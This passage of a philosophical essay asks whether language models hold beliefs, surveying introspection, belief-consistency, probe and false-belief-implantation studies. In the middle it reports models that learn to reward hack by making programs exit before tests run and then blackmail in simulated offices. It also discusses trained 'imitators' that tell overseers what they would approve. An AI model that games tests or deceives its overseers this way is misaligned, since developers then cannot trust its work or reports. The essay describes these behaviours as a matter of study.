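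They then looked for a sign of grounding that didn't require reading the reports. In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, they estimated how much each component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that the accurate models' choices and reports came partly from the same source. But the evidence is weaker than 32 independent pairs would provide, because all the accurate reporters came from the 3,000-step version of the original model and all the inaccurate ones from the 1,000-step version. Some other difference between those two versions might explain the gap in similarity.

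### From an internal state to a belief

Scriven's designers could not check what their truthful robot said about its feelings, but experimenters who inject a concept into a model can check its report, because they know what they injected. Later researchers have used that knowledge to train models to report such changes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes training that worked for concepts not used in the training and produced no false alarms when nothing had been injected. This is close to what Jones did for Dick. A model trained this way could give grounded and accurate reports, and we would then have to ask what it was reporting.

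When Opus 4.1 correctly reports "dust", it has access to a pattern of activity related to dust. But one cannot believe dust, only something about it, such as that the shelf is dusty or that dust makes people sneeze. Lindsey suggests that future experiments might use patterns for whole statements. Even if a model in such an experiment correctly reported a thought that it was raining, we could not tell from the report whether the model believed this or merely had the idea in mind, the difference that Hume and Russell tried to explain.

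The same is true of thinking. In another experiment, a model copied out a sentence after Lindsey had told it to think about aquariums. Its activations resembled the pattern for aquariums more closely than when he had told it not to think about them, though some resemblance remained. The pattern alone gives us no reason to say that the model was working anything out about aquariums, though it is natural to say that it was thinking about them.

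The washing machine example comes closer to belief. The state the model describes also guides its choices, so if it reports that Gregor Samsa cares about noise, it picks the quieter machine for him. This begins to look like a belief about Gregor Samsa, mostly because of the choices. If the model had made the same choices but described them badly, as it did after 1,000 steps, we would have nearly as much reason to attribute the belief to it, just as we attribute beliefs to a dog that can't describe itself.

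A grounded report is still some evidence of what a model believes. If the state behind a model's report "I believe it is raining" also led it to advise taking a coat, and changed when somebody told it that the rain had stopped, the report would be one piece of evidence among several. If the state led only to the report, the model would be like Martin at his most confident, telling himself that the restaurant will survive, except that we would have no other behaviour from which to judge its beliefs, as we do with Martin.

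## Behavioural and internal evidence that a language model believes something

Besides asking a language model what it believes, we can ask it other questions whose answers the belief should affect. If Anna believes the shop shuts at six, she should be able to tell her brother when to set out, and should turn down a bet that it will be open at seven.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, questioned nine models in this way, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to discover who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment with two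 conditions and judged whether the first would give the higher average result.

The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about likelihood, and had the model state a probability, pick one of five probability ranges, or pick one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own threshold for acting, and the other 12 set the threshold at one-third, 20%, 10% or 5%, each in three ways. For the one-third threshold, the researchers told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one-third, told it that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered it a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. Someone who wants the best result on average should make the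 same choice in all three versions, because each favours acting when the probability is above one-third.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers about a case depended on a single number, *z*. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient is ill or the player is a werewolf. They used most of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depended on *z*. For the cases they had held back, they inferred *z* from some answers, such as the three about likelihood, and used it to predict the others.

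The researchers scored the predictions by concordance, which is the proportion of pairs of patients ranked in the right order. Each pair has one patient the model chose to screen and one it didn't, and the order is right if the predicted chance of screening is higher for the first. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance checks only the order, so predictions could score well even if they were all too high. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the variation in the answers the predictions explained, which was about 60 to 90% for the most capable models. Less capable models did much worse on both measures.

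One number per case was enough, since adding a second did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked was over 90% as useful for predicting their other answers as an estimate of *z* based on all the remaining answers.

For the twelve decisions with a set standard, the researchers also used a formula that ignores the wording and considers only the threshold for acting, *t*:

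logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b*[logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)]

An event with a probability of 0.7 has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3, and its logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. The number *a* measures the model's general leaning towards or away from acting, and *b* measures how sharply its choices change as *z* passes the threshold.

Suppose, using invented values, that *z* is 0.7, *a* is 0 and *b* is 2. The odds for *z* are then 7/3. A threshold of 1/3 has odds of 1/2, so the odds for *z* are 14/3 times as large. Because *b* is 2, we square this ratio to get odds of about 21.8 to 1 that the model will act, or a chance of about 96%. A threshold of 0.8, which is higher than any in the study, has odds of 4, so the ratio is only 7/12. Squaring it gives odds of about 0.34 to 1, or a chance of about 25%. A model that followed its instructions exactly would have an *a* of 0 and a *b* so large that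 it always acted when *z* was above *t* and never when it was below.

The researchers also used the formula for a harder test. They estimated *a* and *b* from two of the three wordings and predicted the decisions under the third, or estimated them from two domains and predicted the decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions still put nearly all the pairs in the right order and explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. This is the study's most impressive result, because a belief about a patient shouldn't depend on whether the next question is about a bet.

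### Answers that would count against belief

The models could have failed this test. Suppose a model screens a patient when the standard is a 20% chance of disease, but doesn't screen the same patient when the standard is 5%. No single degree of belief is consistent with both decisions. An occasional inconsistency would be noise, but if a model often did this, we could not explain its decisions by how likely it took the disease to be. A model might also rank patients in one order when it stated probabilities and in an unrelated order when it bet. The number inferred from its statements would then fail to predict its bets, and we would have no reason to think that one belief explained both.

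The formula's simplicity matters because a number between 0 and 1 can have endlessly many digits, so with a complicated enough rule for reading them, a single number could encode any 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder prevented this by requiring that a higher *z* always make acting more likely.

Some researchers doubt that models have beliefs because a change of wording can reverse their decisions, or because their decisions don't match the probabilities they state. A model might put the chance of disease at 60% and still refuse a bet on it that wins two points or loses one. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models often showed this kind of mismatch, tending to require a higher probability to bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. The difference largely disappeared in the most capable models. A person who hates gambling might also refuse the bet and still have an opinion about the patient. If a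 model's bets are always a little too cautious but still follow its stated probabilities, the problem may be in how it turns beliefs into decisions. The objection is stronger when nobody can find a consistent relation between a model's decisions and its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder tried only a few wordings, and they didn't test whether a model would keep its answer if a user insisted that it was wrong.

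A hospital's risk calculator could pass the same test. It turns a patient's age and medical history into a number, and we could easily program it to compare that number with any threshold, cost or bet. Hardly anyone would say that it believes the patient is ill. The language models did this for patients, games and experiments without anyone programming a rule for each. That is a real difference, but the test measures only how well the answers fit together. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

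Each question also restated the facts of the case and asked the model to reason before it answered. The answers may have agreed because the model worked out much the same estimate each time, whereas Anna's belief about the shop exists before anybody asks. A philosopher who identifies belief with a set of dispositions could reply that the model's reliable disposition to reach the same estimate also exists before anybody asks. This is a fair reply about facts the model learned in training, such as the capital of Australia, but it is less convincing for a patient whose profile first appears in the question.

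### Looking for a belief inside the model

Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations will want to know what happens inside the model. Researchers often study this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false, record its activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. For many probes, training means finding a single direction in the space of activations such that true sentences lie further along it than false ones. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentences, so using it is rather like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone accepts a claim.

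A probe can classify sentences accurately without detecting anything like belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that sorted sentences such as "Penguins can fly" as true or false with high accuracy. None of the sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after they trained the probe on other negated sentences. The probe was therefore not detecting whether the model took a sentence to be true.

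"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, which a state can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires that the state usually mark true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. Coherence requires that it treat related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. Uniformity requires that we can read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or people. Use requires that the state help determine what the model writes, in the way appropriate to a belief.

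Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering the state and seeing what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether someone who wants to stay dry in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we pushed its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the state had been guiding its advice. This is close to the role Lewis wanted Jones's belief about the rain to play, which was to combine with a desire to produce the right action.

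Use most clearly distinguishes a belief from information that is merely present in the model. Accuracy has a different source, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to Davidson's principle of charity. They say they include uniformity because it makes a state useful to us. In an experiment they cite, the direction that separated true from false sentences differed between positive and negative statements about cities. If a model tracked truth differently for different kinds of sentence, its beliefs would be harder for us to read, but it would not obviously have fewer of them.

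A probe that meets these standards might still have found the model's record of what people generally say, rather than what the model believes. More data will not easily fix this, because researchers need to train probes on sentences whose truth nobody seriously disputes, which most people also accept and anyone can check online. Coherence doesn't rule out that possibility, since what people generally say is fairly consistent too.

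### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can also implant a false belief in a model and check whether it behaves like the model's other beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and repeated this separately for 23 other false claims. For comparison, they also tried putting each claim in the model's instructions without training it, and editing the claim directly into the parts of the network that store facts.

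The researchers then gave the model tasks that the claim should affect. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The trained model and the model that had only read the claim in its instructions both usually answered as if 450°F were right, but direct editing worked badly.

The other two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the claim. Told that its training had included something false and asked to answer from common sense, the instructed model often dropped the claim, while the trained model mostly kept it. The trained model also tended to keep the claim through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a similar experiment with a model built for reasoning, giving it more time to think had little effect.

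The model's persistence when challenged shows that it was doing more than repeating an instruction, but persistence is an odd test of belief, because beliefs, unlike Gendler's aliefs, usually respond to evidence. If Anna kept saying that the shop shut at six while standing in front of a sign that said eight, we would call her stubborn. The challenges in the study were mostly argument and pressure rather than new facts about ovens, so the model's persistence need not have been unreasonable. It would still be reassuring to know that a good enough reason would change its answer.

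Some of the false beliefs appeared in one setting but not in another. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems. But when shown a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. The model is a little like Juliet, whose marking expresses a different belief from her arguments. Asking which answer reveals what the model really believes may be as unhelpful as it was in her case.

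Slocum and colleagues also used probes trained on ordinary facts, which classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The exceptions were the most outrageous claims. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news about events after the model's original training data ended. Detecting an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

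### When a belief fails to shape later learning

A belief should also affect what someone learns next. A woman who thinks mushroom-picking is harmless won't conclude from doing it that she is reckless. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) looked for a similar effect in models that learn to reward hack, which means earning reward in training without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can run. Such models can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing someone in a simulated office. A prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this spread, and Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand would do the same.

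Researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. By the kind of test that Slocum and colleagues had used, it believed that hacking was acceptable. But once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

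The method did work when the researchers used documents to connect hacking with particular ethical opinions that the model had not associated with it before. After learning to hack, the model expressed those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add a new association more reliably than it can override an old one. The model may have acquired the view that hacking is acceptable while keeping an older association between hacking and bad conduct, and the older association may have determined what the model learned. Similarly, a man who has given up a strict religion may sincerely believe that dancing is harmless and still feel wicked when he dances. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the belief, but it shows that a state can pass many tests for belief without having all the effects we would expect a belief to have.

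Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its instructions. They define "believes" as "behaves as if it believes". They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions about claims it had not met in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The success rate rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 claims, and to 86% with 10,000 claims.

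The rule about sources is stricter than our ordinary standard, since Anna can say "The sign says it shuts at six" and fully believe it. But a model may use the same words to go along with a claim it doesn't accept. When the researchers then rewarded the model for leaving out the source, its scores rose further. They warn that training a model directly on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The model may have learned to believe the claims, or only to leave out their source.

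To check, they estimated from the model's activity which words it was inclined towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words came up much more when the text relied on a false claim from the instructions than when it relied on a true one. In the trained models, there was hardly any difference. This fits with the training having changed what the model accepted, but a model that had learned to keep words like "false" out of its answers might also show less sign of them in its activity.

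### Rewarding right answers

If we could train a model to report its beliefs honestly, we might not need such indirect tests. Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. It is hardest where developers can't check the answers themselves. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

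Their proof assumes that the system has beliefs, in the form of a causal model of its surroundings that gives each possibility a probability. It also assumes that the system and its questioners divide the world up in the same way, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. An answer is honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. If the system is capable enough and has enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to train an honest system.

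In one example, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training. One possible system learns to report whether the code is correct, while another, the imitator, learns to report whether the engineer would judge it correct. Both give the same answers throughout training and get the same marks. They differ only later, when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that selects only for high marks may therefore produce the imitator. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system will be an imitator, because only an imitator gets full marks.

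When the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that such a method may go wrong, not how likely that is. Simple systems or common training methods might favour honesty for reasons that the theorem leaves out. The theorem also doesn't cover developers who look inside the system and choose between the two on that basis. Because the proof assumes that beliefs exist, it can't establish whether language models have any.

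Correct answers are uncertain evidence of what a model believes. Dick, for example, might have learned to say whatever Jones would applaud. In Smolin and Wilder's study, *z* might be the model's estimate of whether a doctor would diagnose kidney disease. If doctors are usually right, the 16 answers would fit together almost as well as if *z* were its estimate of whether the patient has the disease. The model might then still have a belief, but it would be about what a doctor would diagnose.

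### Current positions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models have beliefs. They start with what the models do, such as answer questions, rather than with a theory of the mind or the details of the computation. They reason that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing something implies believing it. They extend this reasoning to desires and intentions. A sceptic could object that answering does not imply knowing, since we also say that a calculator answers a question, and few people infer that it knows any arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever deny that such talk about language models is only loose or metaphorical, but our ordinary use of "answer" developed among people, for whom answering and knowing usually go together.

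Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of the leading philosophical theories, but they leave open whether the models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. The consistent decisions Smolin and Wilder found are some evidence of such dispositions, though only for hypothetical choices.

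Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists like Dennett, so they ask how well we can predict a model by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard an AI system as acting on beliefs and desires. On either approach, results like Smolin and Wilder's bear directly on whether a model has beliefs. Someone who holds that Block's conversation machine believes nothing will also want to know how the model produces its answers.

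The case for belief is easier to make for a model that acts over a longer period. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In one simulated town, an agent whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and added their suggestions to the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for the agent's belief that *p* is a sentence in its file that says *p*. The agent's program uses that sentence, together with the agent's goals, in planning, so the sentence affects what the agent does much as a belief would. Being in the file would not by itself make the sentence a belief, any more than being in Anna's diary would. Because of this role in planning, they argue, such agents have beliefs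 according to most leading theories. Schwitzgebel's account is an exception because it includes feelings. If the agents have none, they would be in-between cases at best on his account.

Murray Shanahan argued in a 2022 paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences of words. He pointed out that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that his argument confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and tracking the truth about lions and rivers helped them do it. A model might likewise track which sentences are true because that helps it predict text.

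That reply defeats the argument from word prediction, but Shanahan had another reason for caution. He thought that nothing fully counts as a belief about the world unless the believer can revise it using evidence from the world. A model that only receives text can't go and look at a map. He allowed that a language model might be part of a larger system that can. The language agents are at least a step in that direction, since they observe what happens in their town and change their plans. His caution still has some force for a model that answers a single question about a patient, because the model can take account of a test result that someone types in but can't find out whether the result is right.

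### Who the believer would be

If something in these systems has beliefs, we still have to say what it is. Most models hold many conversations at once, and the same model may say different things in different conversations. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin set out the candidates, drawing partly on David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025).

One candidate for what holds the beliefs is the trained model, meaning the network's design and numerical settings. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts for us to attribute one coherent set of beliefs to it. The hardware is another candidate, but one conversation may move from a machine in New York to one in Texas, and a single machine may handle many conversations at once.

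The remaining candidate for the believer is the conversation. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the virtual instance view, the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. Chalmers prefers to identify the believer with the whole thread of the conversation, because companies sometimes switch a user from one model to another partway through, and on his view the believer survives the switch.

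Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. A model produces its words in separate steps, and he thinks the only links between them, the transcript and the similarity of the network from one step to the next, are too weak. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also passes forward much of what it has already computed about the earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st step draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. Birch could reply that the model could recompute all of this from the transcript. But a different model would compute something else from the same transcript, which supports Beckmann and Butlin's claim that a change of model brings a change of believer.

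To test how much a single conversation matters, Smolin and Wilder had two of their models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also usually predicted later answers after the same piece better than answers after another, though they helped predict those too. It therefore makes sense to say that different conversations come to hold different beliefs about a question like who the werewolf is. It seems more natural to attribute a belief about the capital of Australia to the model, since the model learned the answer in training and gives it in almost any conversation.

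Neither answer deals well with roles. If a user asks a model to play a Victorian doctor, it may explain with conviction that bad air causes cholera, and a minute later, out of character, say that a bacterium does. Beckmann and Butlin introduce two further candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona that the model takes on across many. They point to evidence that personas have a basis inside the network. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and training a model to write insecure code can bring out a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations.

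We don't say that an actor playing the doctor believes in bad air, because outside the theatre he believes something else. This comparison is less helpful for a language model, because its usual manner as a helpful assistant is also a character that its developers trained it to adopt. But we can still check whether the model treats the doctor's claim as false while it speaks for him. In Sutradhar and Roger's original model, words like "false" appeared in the internal activity even when the text went along with a false claim. If the same happened while a model played the doctor, that would be some reason to say that the belief about bad air was only part of the performance.
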